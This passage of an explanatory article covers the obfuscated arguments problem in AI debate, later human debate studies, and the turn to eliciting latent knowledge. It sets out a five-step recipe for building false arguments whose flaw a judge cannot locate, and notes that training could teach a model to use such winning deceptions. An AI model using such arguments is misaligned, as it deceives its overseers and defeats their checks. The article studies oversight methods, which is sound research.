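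This example isn't obfuscated, because an honest debater who understands the puzzle knows to challenge the answer to the first subquestion. It might still fool a judge. 15ongm's teacher had talked about the track doing work on the train and why conservation of momentum didn't apply, but 15ongm was still confused about how to solve the problem.

The trees in the write-up were harder to attack. At every early branch point, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than to look at every node. One reader noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater had assigned probabilities that spread the doubt equally over the parts of the argument. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done the same, so the debater's other knowledge of the ball hadn't helped narrow down the search.

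The problem also appeared outside the structured debates. Barnes and Christiano linked to free-text examples, including a debate in which one person explained an argument and the other asked questions about it. It was less clear how much obfuscation helped there, because dishonest debaters could already use ambiguity, change the subject or deliberately misinterpret their opponent. The rules of the structured debates had prevented many of these easier tactics.

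### Honest arguments with the same weakness

For comparison, the write-up included two partly finished trees for honest answers. They also became long and fragile.

One, for "Switch", already had around 30 nodes in each tree with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement at the leaves was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. For the honest debater to win at a leaf, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which was probably unreasonable.

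The scoring rule shows where such a high figure could come from. Suppose the honest debater gives a true claim a probability of 99.9%, and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. If the judge accepts the claim, the honest debater gains ln(0.999 / 0.96), or about 0.04 points, on the opponent. If the judge rejects it, the honest debater loses ln(0.04 / 0.001), or about 3.7 points. The honest debater therefore comes out ahead on average only if the chance that the judge accepts the claim is above

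3.69 / (3.69 + 0.04) ≈ 98.9%.

A layperson would have to distinguish a claim that is 99% likely to be true from one that is 96% likely. Both would normally count as "almost certainly true".

Such small differences matter because they add up. The dishonest debater can agree that each claim is very likely true and still say that the whole argument is unreliable. The table shows the chance that every claim is true, assuming for simplicity that the claims are independent and the argument needs all of them.

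| Chance that each claim is true | All of 30 claims are true | All of 60 claims are true |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 29% | 9% |
| 99% | 74% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 94% |

A judge who is 99% confident in each of 60 claims has good reason to be only about 55% confident in the conclusion, even if the whole argument is correct. The claims in a real tree would overlap and some might not be essential, so the judge's confidence would usually drop less than this.

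The other honest tree was for "Three bergs", the puzzle about icebergs containing air, unfrozen water and an iron spike. It had more than 20 nodes, but only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the debate had reached node 9, because whoever wrote the tree hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotes could support it. The honest debater would have had to reorganise that part of the argument to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy from both the water and the air.

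An honest debater can therefore be right about the conclusion and still lose because of a poorly chosen step. The two unfinished trees show that people who know the right answer and try to explain it honestly can produce arguments that are hard to distinguish from obfuscated ones. They don't show how long an honest argument has to be, because better preparation might have fixed node 9, and someone with more practice might have found a shorter explanation for either puzzle.

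### Could anything give an obfuscated argument away?

Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on many steps, but Barnes and Christiano rejected these features as a test because honest arguments can share them. The honest trees also had many nodes where a single mistake could spoil the conclusion. A limit on length would stop some dishonest debaters, but it would also rule out the questions that debate was meant to help with, where the full explanation is too long for the judge to read.

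The judge also can't reliably recognise an obfuscated argument by checking whether it gives the debater's real reasons for believing the conclusion. The RSA-2048 argument would fail this check, because nobody concludes that the number is prime by deciding that it has no factors on either side of X. But honest arguments would often fail it too. An honest debater may have reached the right answer through intuitive shortcuts that the judge has no reason to trust, and then has to justify the intuition or build a longer argument without it.

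A physicist might see immediately that the streetcar's speed doesn't change. A layperson may need to hear why a sideways push can't speed it up, whether the switch between tracks gives it a push forwards, and why it doesn't behave like a skater. The physicist may not have thought about any of this when answering the question. If the judge rejected explanations that differed from the physicist's own reasoning, the physicist would lose for trying to make the answer understandable.

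The write-up claimed more generally that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they can prove to a layperson at that level of confidence, in a reasonable length of time and with every step understandable. Experts' concepts make their own reasoning much shorter, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than a logical argument from simpler principles.

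A reader proposed letting the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated, similar to the meta-debate question the team had added to deal with misleading implications. The reply called this the obvious next step but expressed doubt that it would work, because the honest debater might not be able to defend their suspicion. They might only be able to say that they had solved a lot of physics problems, and that one approach felt clean while the other felt likely to get messy.

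The dishonest debater could say the same about the honest argument. The judge would then have to decide whose feeling to trust more, without the experience that either feeling was supposed to be based on. If the debaters tried to support their suspicions with evidence from past problems, they would need another argument, which could also become too long to check.

The same reader had summarised the finding by saying that an expert could support a false claim with arguments that didn't immediately look suspect, and that an equally competent expert couldn't find the flaw in them. The reply agreed, except that the arguments only need to avoid looking suspicious to the judge. The honest expert may well find them suspicious, but this doesn't help unless they can explain why to a judge who knows much less.

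### What was new

Irving and others had already raised the general problem, so Barnes and Christiano said their only new contribution was an observation about people debating in ordinary language. They had observed that a dishonest debater could often create this situation in a way that seemed hard to distinguish from honest debating.

The physics examples suggested that dishonest debaters might have a strategy that worked on many subjects, and the write-up included a recipe for it.

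## How can a debater build an argument whose flaw nobody can find?

A debater can do it by repeatedly splitting a claim in two, so that nobody can tell which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano gave a recipe for this. The debater starts with an answer to defend, which may or may not be true, and then does the following:

1. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
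2. Make sure the subclaim is substantive enough to support the answer if everyone assumes it is true.
3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.
5. Repeat the procedure to defend these new claims.

For example, suppose a toy shop made a profit last year. Both debaters know this from its tax return, but neither has seen the monthly accounts. The dishonest debater has to argue that the shop made a loss, and makes two claims:

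- The shop made a loss between January and June.
- If it did, it made a loss over the whole year.

The first claim would probably be true if the shop had lost money over the year. But toy shops earn much of their money before Christmas, so even a profitable one could easily be losing money in June. An honest accountant might well start with the same claim.

Together, the two claims imply that the shop made a loss last year, so they can't both be true. If the shop was in profit by June, the first claim is wrong. If it was losing money in June, it must have recovered by December, and the second claim is wrong. Without the monthly accounts, neither debater can tell which claim is wrong.

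The subclaim needs to be about 50% likely because the honest debater would know where to attack if it were much more or less likely. "The shop sells toys" is certainly true, so the mistake would have to be in the claim that selling toys leads to a loss. "The shop spent more than it earned last year" is just as easy to attack, because both debaters know it is false.

The debater can build the argument without deliberately planting a mistake. They know that the answer is false and that the two claims imply it, so at least one claim must be false, but they don't need to know which one. Knowing would be a disadvantage in a debate between AI systems, because the opponent is a copy of the same model and would probably know too.

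After many rounds, the dishonest debater can end up in a good position because the honest debater has challenged a claim that happens to be true, which is easy to defend. Or the honest debater may have kept challenging the implications and never the subclaims, so the dishonest debater can treat the subclaims as agreed, even if they are false. Once everyone has accepted that the shop was losing money in June and that its Christmas stock arrived too late to sell, it is easy to argue that it made a loss over the year.

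### The example from formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also described a version in formal logic that lets us count the false claims exactly. The statement P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false. "If it is raining, the street is wet" therefore counts as true whenever it isn't raining.

Let F be the false answer. The dishonest debater picks a proposition A that has a 50% chance of being true, and claims:

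- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Exactly one of claims (1) and (2) is false. It is claim (2) if A is true and claim (1) if A is false.

Repeating the same kind of split would create too many false claims. To defend a claim X, the debater would pick a new proposition Y and claim both Y and Y ⇒ X. Even if X were true, Y would be false half the time. After ten levels, about a third of the leaves would be false, and the honest debater could easily find one by choosing at random.

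From the second level on, Barnes and Christiano therefore defend X with a different pair of claims, Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X. If both are true, X must be true. The table shows what happens in each case.

| X | Y | Y ⇒ X | (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | True |
| False | True | False | True |
| False | False | True | False |

If X is true, both claims are true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on Y.

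The last claim is logically equivalent to "if Y is false, then X". The two claims therefore form an argument by cases, like the dishonest argument about the lock, that X holds whether Y is true or false.

To continue the argument for F, the debater picks B to defend claim (1) and C to defend claim (2). This produces four claims:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

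Only one of these is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

| The facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | 1.1 |
| A is false and B is false | 1.2 |
| A is true and C is true | 2.1 |
| A is true and C is false | 2.2 |

Each further level doubles the number of claims without adding a mistake, because a true claim splits into two true claims and a false claim splits into one true and one false claim. After d levels, one of the 2ᵈ leaves is false. As with the lock, random choices reach it with probability 1/2ᵈ, or 1 in 1,024 at ten levels.

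The full tree would need 1,023 propositions if every split used a new one. But a debate follows only one branch, so the dishonest debater has to think of only ten.

Splitting a claim into more parts makes the mistake even harder to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* considers a debate with q subclaims per round and d rounds, in which the honest debater picks a subclaim at random each round. If there is only one mistake, catching it takes about qᵈ debates on average. With three subclaims and ten rounds, that is 59,049 debates, so a model in training would almost never lose points for this kind of lie.

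### Could a cleverer search find the flaw?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that a better search strategy wouldn't help much if the only way to learn about a leaf is to ask a human to judge it. This holds even if the person or program doing the search can see the whole tree and question the dishonest debater. For a ten-level tree in which every claim needs two true subclaims, reaching the right verdict at least 90% of the time would take at least 820 human judgements, which is little better than checking all 1,024 leaves.

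The same paper shows that mistakes are easier to find when a conclusion doesn't depend on every subclaim. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 studies support it, and the dishonest debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, the debater must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66 studies, so checking one at random would reveal a mistake about a quarter of the time. But if the debater says that only 50 studies support the claim, being wrong about one is enough to change the result, and a random check might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The recipe produces fragile arguments like the second one, because the answer always depends on both claims.

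The honest debater could also do better by knowing something about the propositions. The 1 in 1,024 figure applies when neither debater can decide any of them. If the honest debater could judge each one correctly 70% of the time, they would reach the false leaf in about 3% of ten-level debates, since 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03. With 90% accuracy, they would reach it about 35% of the time. The dishonest debater could make the argument longer, but at 90% accuracy they would need 66 levels to bring the chance back down to about 1 in 1,000.

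The calculation also assumes that the propositions are independent, so that learning whether one is true reveals nothing about the others. If ten propositions were always either all true or all false, a correct guess about the first would also give the answers to the other nine, and the honest debater would find the mistake half the time.

The honest debater can also show the judge that the dishonest debater can't decide the propositions either. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, published in June 2024, explores this idea using the factoring problem. The honest debater multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of the opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives the wrong answer, the honest debater can reveal the factor and show that the opponent was only pretending to know.

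A reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against the opponent only if the new problem was known to be about as hard as the original, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalise this similarity. The honest debater also can't always create a suitable test problem. In the toy shop debate, they might need to find a similar shop whose monthly accounts they had seen and their opponent hadn't.

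### Would the recipe work on any question?

The formal logic example proves that a debater with enough suitable propositions can make a flaw as hard to find as they like, even without knowing where the flaw is, but it leaves open whether ordinary questions have enough of these propositions.

In formal logic, the propositions don't have to be relevant, so A could be "there is an even number of fish in Lake Geneva". The dishonest debater would then claim that if the number of fish is even, the toy shop made a loss. This is true in formal logic whenever the number is odd, but a judge would reject it immediately because fish have nothing to do with the shop's accounts. The subclaims in the recipe therefore have to be related to the answer and sound natural.

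But the more relevant a subclaim is, the more likely it is that someone who understands the answer can also tell whether the subclaim is true. A physicist who knows why melting ice leaves the water level unchanged can probably judge most claims about the ice's weight and volume. The dishonest debater has to find claims that matter to the answer but that even someone who understands it can't judge, and may need a new one in every round.

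The leaves also have to be simple enough for the judge to assess. In the formal example, every leaf still contains claims nobody can decide. A real dishonest debater would have to break these down into claims the judge can check, without making the mistake easier to find.

The physics trees suggested that debaters could build such arguments at least some of the time, and Barnes told Filan that she thought people could get good at it with practice. In the discussion of the December 2020 write-up, a reader wondered whether the problem was unique to physics. The reply mentioned one difficulty with testing the strategy on people: AI models might be able to use it even if humans aren't naturally very good at it.

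In a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, another reader suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in certain circumstances. The debater has to spread the chance of a mistake over many leaves. This is easy when the argument is about the factors of a large number, but it may often be hard in ways that researchers could learn to recognise. The reader proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about a primality test, to see whether something about the problem makes this difficult.

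The reader also considered a model that has learned to translate a language from text in that language alone. This seems like a bad case for debate, because the model may have no step-by-step reason for its translation. But the reader thought a debater might find it hard to defend a false translation for long without contradicting themselves.

The reply to this comment suggested that weaker forms of obfuscation are probably common. For example, a debater asked for the best option may offer the best one they have found, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. In most such cases, an opponent with more time or computing power could find the better option. Researchers could then detect the obfuscation by checking whether the winner changes when the other debater gets the extra resources. Factoring is harder to deal with because the gap between finding nothing and finding a factor is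 so wide.

In June 2025, Barnes herself wrote that the recipe might well not work for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. She didn't specify the assumptions, but a plausible one is that facts about a subject tend to be connected. For example, a debater who had seen the toy shop's bank balance at the end of June would have a good idea which of the two claims to challenge, even without seeing the monthly accounts.

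## How strong was the evidence, and has anyone repeated the experiments?

The evidence for the obfuscated arguments problem came from worked examples, not measurements. Barnes and Christiano wrote that a dishonest debater could "frequently" create such arguments, but they didn't report how many debates they ran, how many included an obfuscated argument or how often the dishonest side won. Barnes and colleagues hadn't reported how close their debates came to the 90% target either.

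Without a count, it is hard to know what "frequently" means. If judges are right 90% of the time, there is only about a 7% chance that they will make three or more mistakes in ten debates. Three dishonest wins in ten debates would therefore suggest that the rules were falling short, but three in thirty would match the 10% error rate that the target allowed.

Readers can't easily work out the figures themselves because they don't have access to some of the linked documents. One reader asked Barnes and Christiano to release the questions, arguments and objections as a dataset for further research.

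### What the team saw and what it concluded

The team made several claims about the problem, with very different amounts of support.

| Claim | Published support |
|---|---|
| An honest debater can be sure an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake | The water-pipe debate, in which Barnes played both sides |
| Debaters can build such arguments about ordinary physics questions | Three argument trees, and the researchers' impression that it was possible for every question they were studying |
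| Judges can't tell these arguments from honest ones | The researchers' own comparison with two unfinished honest trees |
| The same strategy may work on many subjects | The recipe and the example from formal logic |
| Many important decisions depend on arguments that debate can't check | The researchers' belief, with no experiment |

A single case is enough to show that an honest debater can get stuck. The claim that judges can't tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones needs more evidence, because it concerns what other people would notice. Barnes and Christiano reported no test in which judges read both kinds of argument and tried to tell them apart.

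Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had only come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them". She was pessimistic herself, but didn't think this evidence should necessarily convince anyone else.

A reader of the December 2020 write-up asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws. Barnes replied that the team hadn't done this systematically and that she would be excited to see people run such experiments.

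Even a small test could help distinguish experts who can find flaws from those who are guessing. Suppose an argument has one flaw, five levels down, and an expert must choose between two branches at each level. An expert who guesses will reach the flaw once in 32 attempts on average. One who recognises the right branch 80% of the time will reach it in about a third of attempts, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. In twenty attempts at different arguments, the first would probably succeed at most once, and the second six or seven times.

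### Reasons to doubt the finding

The people who built the arguments also judged that nobody could easily refute them. They may have been right, but a physicist new to the argument might have spotted something they missed. When Barnes played both sides of the water-pipe debate, any gap in her knowledge of physics affected both debaters. Two copies of an AI model would also share gaps, though not necessarily the same ones as Barnes.

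Most of the questions were about physics, and the team avoided questions that a simple argument could settle. This helped the team find weaknesses in debate, but also made honest arguments more likely to be long and hard to follow. So even an exact count of dishonest wins wouldn't show how often the problem would arise on the questions people want AI systems to answer.

It is also plausible, as Barnes wrote in June 2025, that the honest debaters didn't use the right tactics in the debates where the team ran into obfuscation. They could perhaps have made their arguments more stable by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

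In the ice cube puzzle, for example, an honest debater could make the usual argument about displaced water and also point to the pressure at the bottom of the tub. If the tub has straight sides, the water presses on the bottom with a force equal to the total weight of the water and the ice. Melting doesn't change that weight, so the pressure stays the same, and so does the depth of the water. A judge who gets lost in one argument may still follow the other.

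Independent evidence helps because the judge can make one mistake and still reach the right answer. Suppose a judge assesses each of three claims correctly 90% of the time, and the mistakes are unrelated. If the honest argument succeeds only when the judge gets all three right, it succeeds 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time. If each claim supports the answer separately and the judge goes with the majority, the judge is right about 97% of the time.

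Barnes didn't think this would always be possible. She thought it was easy to find examples of things a model might know without having a short, stable argument for them, but that such cases might be relatively rare. Nobody has reported replaying the original debates, so we don't know how many of them better tactics would have rescued.

### Why a few examples might be enough

Many of these objections matter less because the team was looking for failures rather than measuring how often debate works. A single dishonest strategy that keeps winning is enough to make a set of rules unsafe. Training rewards whatever wins, so a model could learn to use that strategy all the time, even if most human debaters would never think of it.

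The high target also made a baseline comparison less important. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time on their own and 75% of the time after a debate. The debate has helped, but a dishonest debater still wins one time in four. The team wanted to know whether honest debaters won reliably, and a few losses that nobody could explain away or prevent were a good reason to think they didn't.

This defence works only if the strategy keeps winning. If a more skilful honest debater could beat it, the rules may be fine and the debaters may need practice. Barnes and colleagues had said that a dishonest strategy counts as a negative result only if it wins "reliably" on at least one question. Neither write-up gives figures showing that an obfuscated argument met this standard.

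The theoretical examples don't depend on the debaters' skill. For example, practice wouldn't help an honest debater find the right setting of a lock with a hundred switches. The experiments therefore only had to show that ordinary arguments about physics could have the same structure. But this similarity was the only part of the finding Barnes and Christiano described as new, so their original contribution is the part that most needs better evidence.

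### Later studies with people

Researchers at New York University and their colleagues later ran several debate experiments with human participants, using reading comprehension instead of physics. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long passages, most of them science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The experts had read the story, while the judges either didn't have time to read it or weren't allowed to.

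For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right or wrong answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotes from the story. The writers received a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for wrong answers because they were harder to defend.

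The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose between two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotes, and some saw the quotes and the arguments. The researchers had selected the wrong answers in different ways, and accuracy varied a little between these groups of questions:

| What the judges saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The story | 63–70% |
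| The story and quotes | 72–74% |
| The story, quotes and arguments | 68–72% |

The workers benefited from the quotes but not from the arguments. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them after finding them too misleading. This was a sensible reaction to being misled, but it also kept good arguments from helping them.

The writers hadn't responded to each other, so nobody could point out a flaw in the opposing argument. Parrish and colleagues suggested that this might explain the result. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired professional writers to write a counter-argument for each side. They also kept only the 16 best judges from a pilot of 32 and gave them five minutes for each decision.

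Judges could now decline to answer. The payments made answering worthwhile only if judges were at least 60% sure in one version of the experiment and at least 75% sure in the other. The table shows their decisions after the second round.

| When it paid to answer | What the judges saw | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% sure | Story and quotes | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
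| At least 60% sure | Story, quotes and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| At least 75% sure | Story and quotes | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| At least 75% sure | Story, quotes and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments again made no significant difference. The researchers checked a sample and rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing probably wasn't the reason. But the judges could also search the story for the answer themselves, so they had less need of the debate. And each side gave only one reply, which is still far from a debate in which an honest debater can keep pressing on a weak point.

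### A study in which debate helped

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) described an experiment that gave debaters more chances to respond to each other and did not give the judge the story. Nineteen people, including 12 members of the university's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Both debaters could read the whole story. In each round they could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes, and the software showed the judge which quotes were genuine.

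The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. After each round, they stated how likely they thought each answer was. Their final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they continued the debate. A judge who finished with 90% on the right answer after two extra rounds would score about −0.25. Like the scoring rule in the OpenAI debates, this penalised overconfidence, and it also gave judges a reason not to let the debate drag on.

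The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to one expert who has a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so having an opponent to challenge their claims helped the judge.

The difference in accuracy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The calculation treated every session as independent, although the same people took part many times and several questions could be about the same story. The researchers also introduced consultancy only in June, several months after the debates started, so the participants in the two formats weren't exactly the same. They ran further checks to address these problems.

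An accuracy of 84% would have been a failure by the OpenAI team's own standard. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some of the reading questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. The better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time.

Judges were also overconfident. When they were at least 95% confident after a debate, they were right only 88% of the time. Their average score was −0.89, barely better than the −1 they would have got by saying "50%" at the start and stopping. This matters for obfuscated arguments because Michael and colleagues hoped that a judge faced with arguments too complex to follow would at least remain uncertain, but an overconfident judge might be sure of a wrong answer.

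Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too soon. Reading the transcripts wouldn't settle this, because a reader would have to think of a better dishonest argument and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

In his October 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) cautioned that the human result covered only one kind of task. He added that a study that year by Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine, John Hughes and others had found the same advantage for debate with AI debaters and human judges. Researchers at DeepMind had tried debate on other tasks, including some with no hidden text, using weaker language models as judges. They didn't get positive results on those.

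### Why these debates might never meet the problem

An obfuscated argument has to be too large for either debater to search. A 5,000-word story is small enough to search, because a debater can reread all of it in about twenty minutes and the text contains the information that settles the question.

Suppose a dishonest debater says that a character never went home. If a sentence in the story shows that he did, the honest debater can quote it. The judge can see that the quote is genuine and understand it without special knowledge. The judge can therefore check the claim in a single step, without a long series of choices between branches.

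Michael and colleagues left out questions that one or two sentences could answer. The remaining questions could require a debater to combine passages from different parts of the story or work out what a character wanted. But debates lasted only 2.7 rounds on average, and each side had room for about 130 words per round. That isn't enough to set out an argument with hundreds of steps, and without recursion the debaters couldn't explore a larger argument piece by piece.

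Dishonest debaters also had easier ways to win. Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of each wrong decision by a judge, often giving more than one. In 46% of these debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence well. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. They labelled only 4%, or one debate out of about 25, as confusing even for an attentive judge.

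The figure could be low because the problem is rare or because the task gave it no chance to appear. A better test would use a text that neither debater could search completely. For example, two debaters might use an archive of a million emails to argue about why a company made a decision. They could know the answer from a reliable summary and still be unable to find the email that disproves a particular false claim.

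Experiments with AI debaters often used the same reading task. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to win two-round debates about QuALITY stories. This training made a judge model 4 percentage points more accurate, which is encouraging for training because the debater learned to win without being told which answers were right. But again the debates were short and the judge could rely on verified quotes.

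*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes work on this task at the AI company Anthropic, where the debaters wrote only opening statements and never saw each other's arguments. The wider research plan did account for obfuscated arguments by allowing a debate to end without a decision if neither side made a complete, convincing case, so the judge wouldn't have to choose between two arguments they couldn't assess. This would stop a dishonest debater from winning with an obfuscated argument, but an honest debater who needed a long argument would get no decision either.

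### Too weak to detect it

In June 2025, Barnes commented on an announcement of prover-estimator debate, the newer set of rules from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. She wanted to see more empirical work on making debate succeed in practice. Someone on the researchers' side agreed, replying that follow-up experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" and that, as a result, there had been too little practical work on the details. They called for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments.

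"Underpowered" usually means a study has too few participants to detect an effect. Here it probably also refers to tasks that are too easy and debates that are too short. Running the 2023 reading experiment with ten times as many people would measure the benefit of debate more precisely, but it wouldn't show what happens when neither debater can find the flaw.

Barnes favoured well-informed, well-trained judges who spend a long time on each debate. She also wanted experimenters to ask whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a modest improvement takes many debates, so each one has to be quick and shallow.

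By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 500 sessions, half of them debates, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 74% to 84%, as in the reading study. If each session took two or three people an hour, that would be well over 1,000 hours of work. In the same number of hours, a team could instead run a few dozen long debates and study every loss. It would learn less about the average benefit of debate but would be much more likely to understand why it fails.

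Another reply said that this high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some of the later ones. The exchange also produced an idea for a dataset in which debaters would see a textbook proof and argue about whether it used a particular theorem, while the judge wouldn't see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a correct proof other than the one in the book. The honest debater couldn't win by finding a mathematical mistake, and would have to explain why the real proof was more natural. This would test whether people can find stable arguments for conclusions that depend partly on experience and taste.

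### A call for new human studies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has asked for more experiments of this kind. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda for outside researchers, cites the OpenAI debates as an example of how human studies can expose flaws in a method. It lists the studies by Parrish, Michael and their colleagues, and a 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues, as earlier work.

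AISI suggests starting with small trials to improve the experimental design. It also wants researchers to check whether cross-examination helps, since Barnes and colleagues reported only informal evidence that it did and Michael and colleagues didn't use it. Testing this would take some care, because an experimenter can only approximate an earlier copy of a person.

AISI also asks for a test of prover-estimator debate with human participants, which nobody had done when it wrote the agenda. Another proposal is to make small changes to what people see in a debate and measure how much the outcome changes. If slightly rewording one claim often reverses the verdict, the argument is fragile in the way that makes obfuscation possible. AISI knew of no earlier work on this question.

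## Why did the researchers turn to eliciting latent knowledge?

After the experiments, Barnes and Christiano believed that debate couldn't elicit everything a model knows. Their evidence was informal, but Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that they were "sufficiently convinced" of the limitation to move on to other things. By then she had stopped working on debate.

The team had wanted a training method that would favour the right answer to any question a model could answer efficiently, using a manageable number of human judgements. Barnes and Christiano explained why this would make AI systems safer. Suppose a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, and it knows that people wouldn't like them. If the model told its supervisors everything it knew, they would foresee the same consequences and could train it not to make such plans. This wouldn't prevent accidents that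 the model didn't foresee, such as a robot walking off a cliff because it doesn't know what cliffs are.

### What limited debaters can settle

The PSPACE and NEXP results depended on debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters have to work in polynomial time, as the judge does, people can trust debate only for problems in a smaller class called MA.

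MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, a wizard, writes a proof, and King Arthur, who has limited time, checks it. Arthur can toss coins and accepts a small chance of being wrong. MA is therefore similar to NP, except that the checker can use randomness.

Merlin can prove that some setting opens the lock with a hundred switches by writing the setting down for Arthur to try. But if he claims that no setting opens it, he may have nothing better to offer than a list of 2¹⁰⁰ failures. An opponent with unlimited computing power would find a working setting if there was one, but an ordinary opponent's failure to find one gives Arthur almost no evidence that none exists.

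Barnes gave Filan an intuitive reason why limited debaters bring the method down to this level. If a debater has no idea where the flaw is, the judge could replace them with dice that choose which branch to inspect. That leaves one debater presenting an argument and a judge checking it with the help of chance, as Merlin and Arthur do. She thought this was fairly obvious when an argument needs every step to be correct, but less clear when some steps offer alternative routes to the conclusion. She had tried to prove the general result and given up, and wasn't sure the team had got all of it right.

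Debate would still be useful under this limit. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, too many for a judge to want to read, and one of them is wrong. A debate that follows random choices has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the mistake. If a model used flawed arguments of this size in a million training debates, it would get caught about 100 times, which might be enough to discourage such arguments if the penalty was large. With 2¹⁰⁰ steps, it would never get caught. Barnes and Christiano therefore expected debate to handle some arguments that are too large for a person but still small compared with the computation used in training. It could also handle larger arguments that stay correct unless many of their steps fail.

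They believed that many important decisions don't have arguments of either kind. To supervise a model that makes such decisions, researchers would need either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or a way to trust what a model has learned from data without proving it again in every debate. Barnes and Christiano had been thinking about the second option, and expected theory and machine learning experiments to be more useful for it than debates between people.

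### Knowledge that comes from experience

The researchers' working hypothesis was that there are broadly two ways to know something. One is to reason step by step, as in a proof or a calculation. The other is to notice patterns in data and apply them to new cases. Debate is designed for the first kind, because an opponent can challenge a step.

Barnes gave Filan an example of the second kind. One debater prefers to solve a physics problem by thinking about energy instead of forces, because that approach has usually worked better for them. The other says forces have worked better in their experience.

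Under the usual rules, the first debater would claim that the energy approach did well on the first half of all the problems they had seen, and also on the second half. The opponent would challenge one of these claims, and the debate would continue to halve the set until it reached a single problem. With 100 million training examples, this would take only about 27 rounds. But the debaters would have to know how well the approach had done on any portion of the data, and after training, a model has the habit it learned but not most of the record that justified it. The debaters would be like the people who knew how many trees were in the forest but not how many were in each half.

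Switching to iterated amplification wouldn't have avoided the problem. Its equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a set of subquestions that includes some the model can't answer, and nobody can reliably recognise a bad set without expanding the whole tree of subquestions. This mattered because Barnes and Christiano mostly expected developers to use something closer to amplification. Barnes said that Irving perhaps took training models with debate more seriously.

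### Imitative generalisation

Christiano first called his proposal for the missing kind of knowledge "learning the prior". Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explained a simplified version that she worked on with him at OpenAI. The method aims to extract the lessons of a large body of data once, in a form that people can read and judge.

Her example is a collection of dog photographs labelled by breed. All the huskies in it happen to be on snow. A second collection has no labels, and some of its huskies are on grass. The people available to label these photographs know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook.

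An image classifier might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or it might learn that a picture with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules work on the training pictures, so training doesn't favor the sensible one. But the second rule fails on pictures of huskies standing on grass.

Imitative generalisation searches for written instructions instead. It scores each candidate on how well people label the known photographs when they follow it, and on how plausible people find it before seeing any of the labels. If z is the set of instructions, xᵢ a photograph and yᵢ its correct label, the score is

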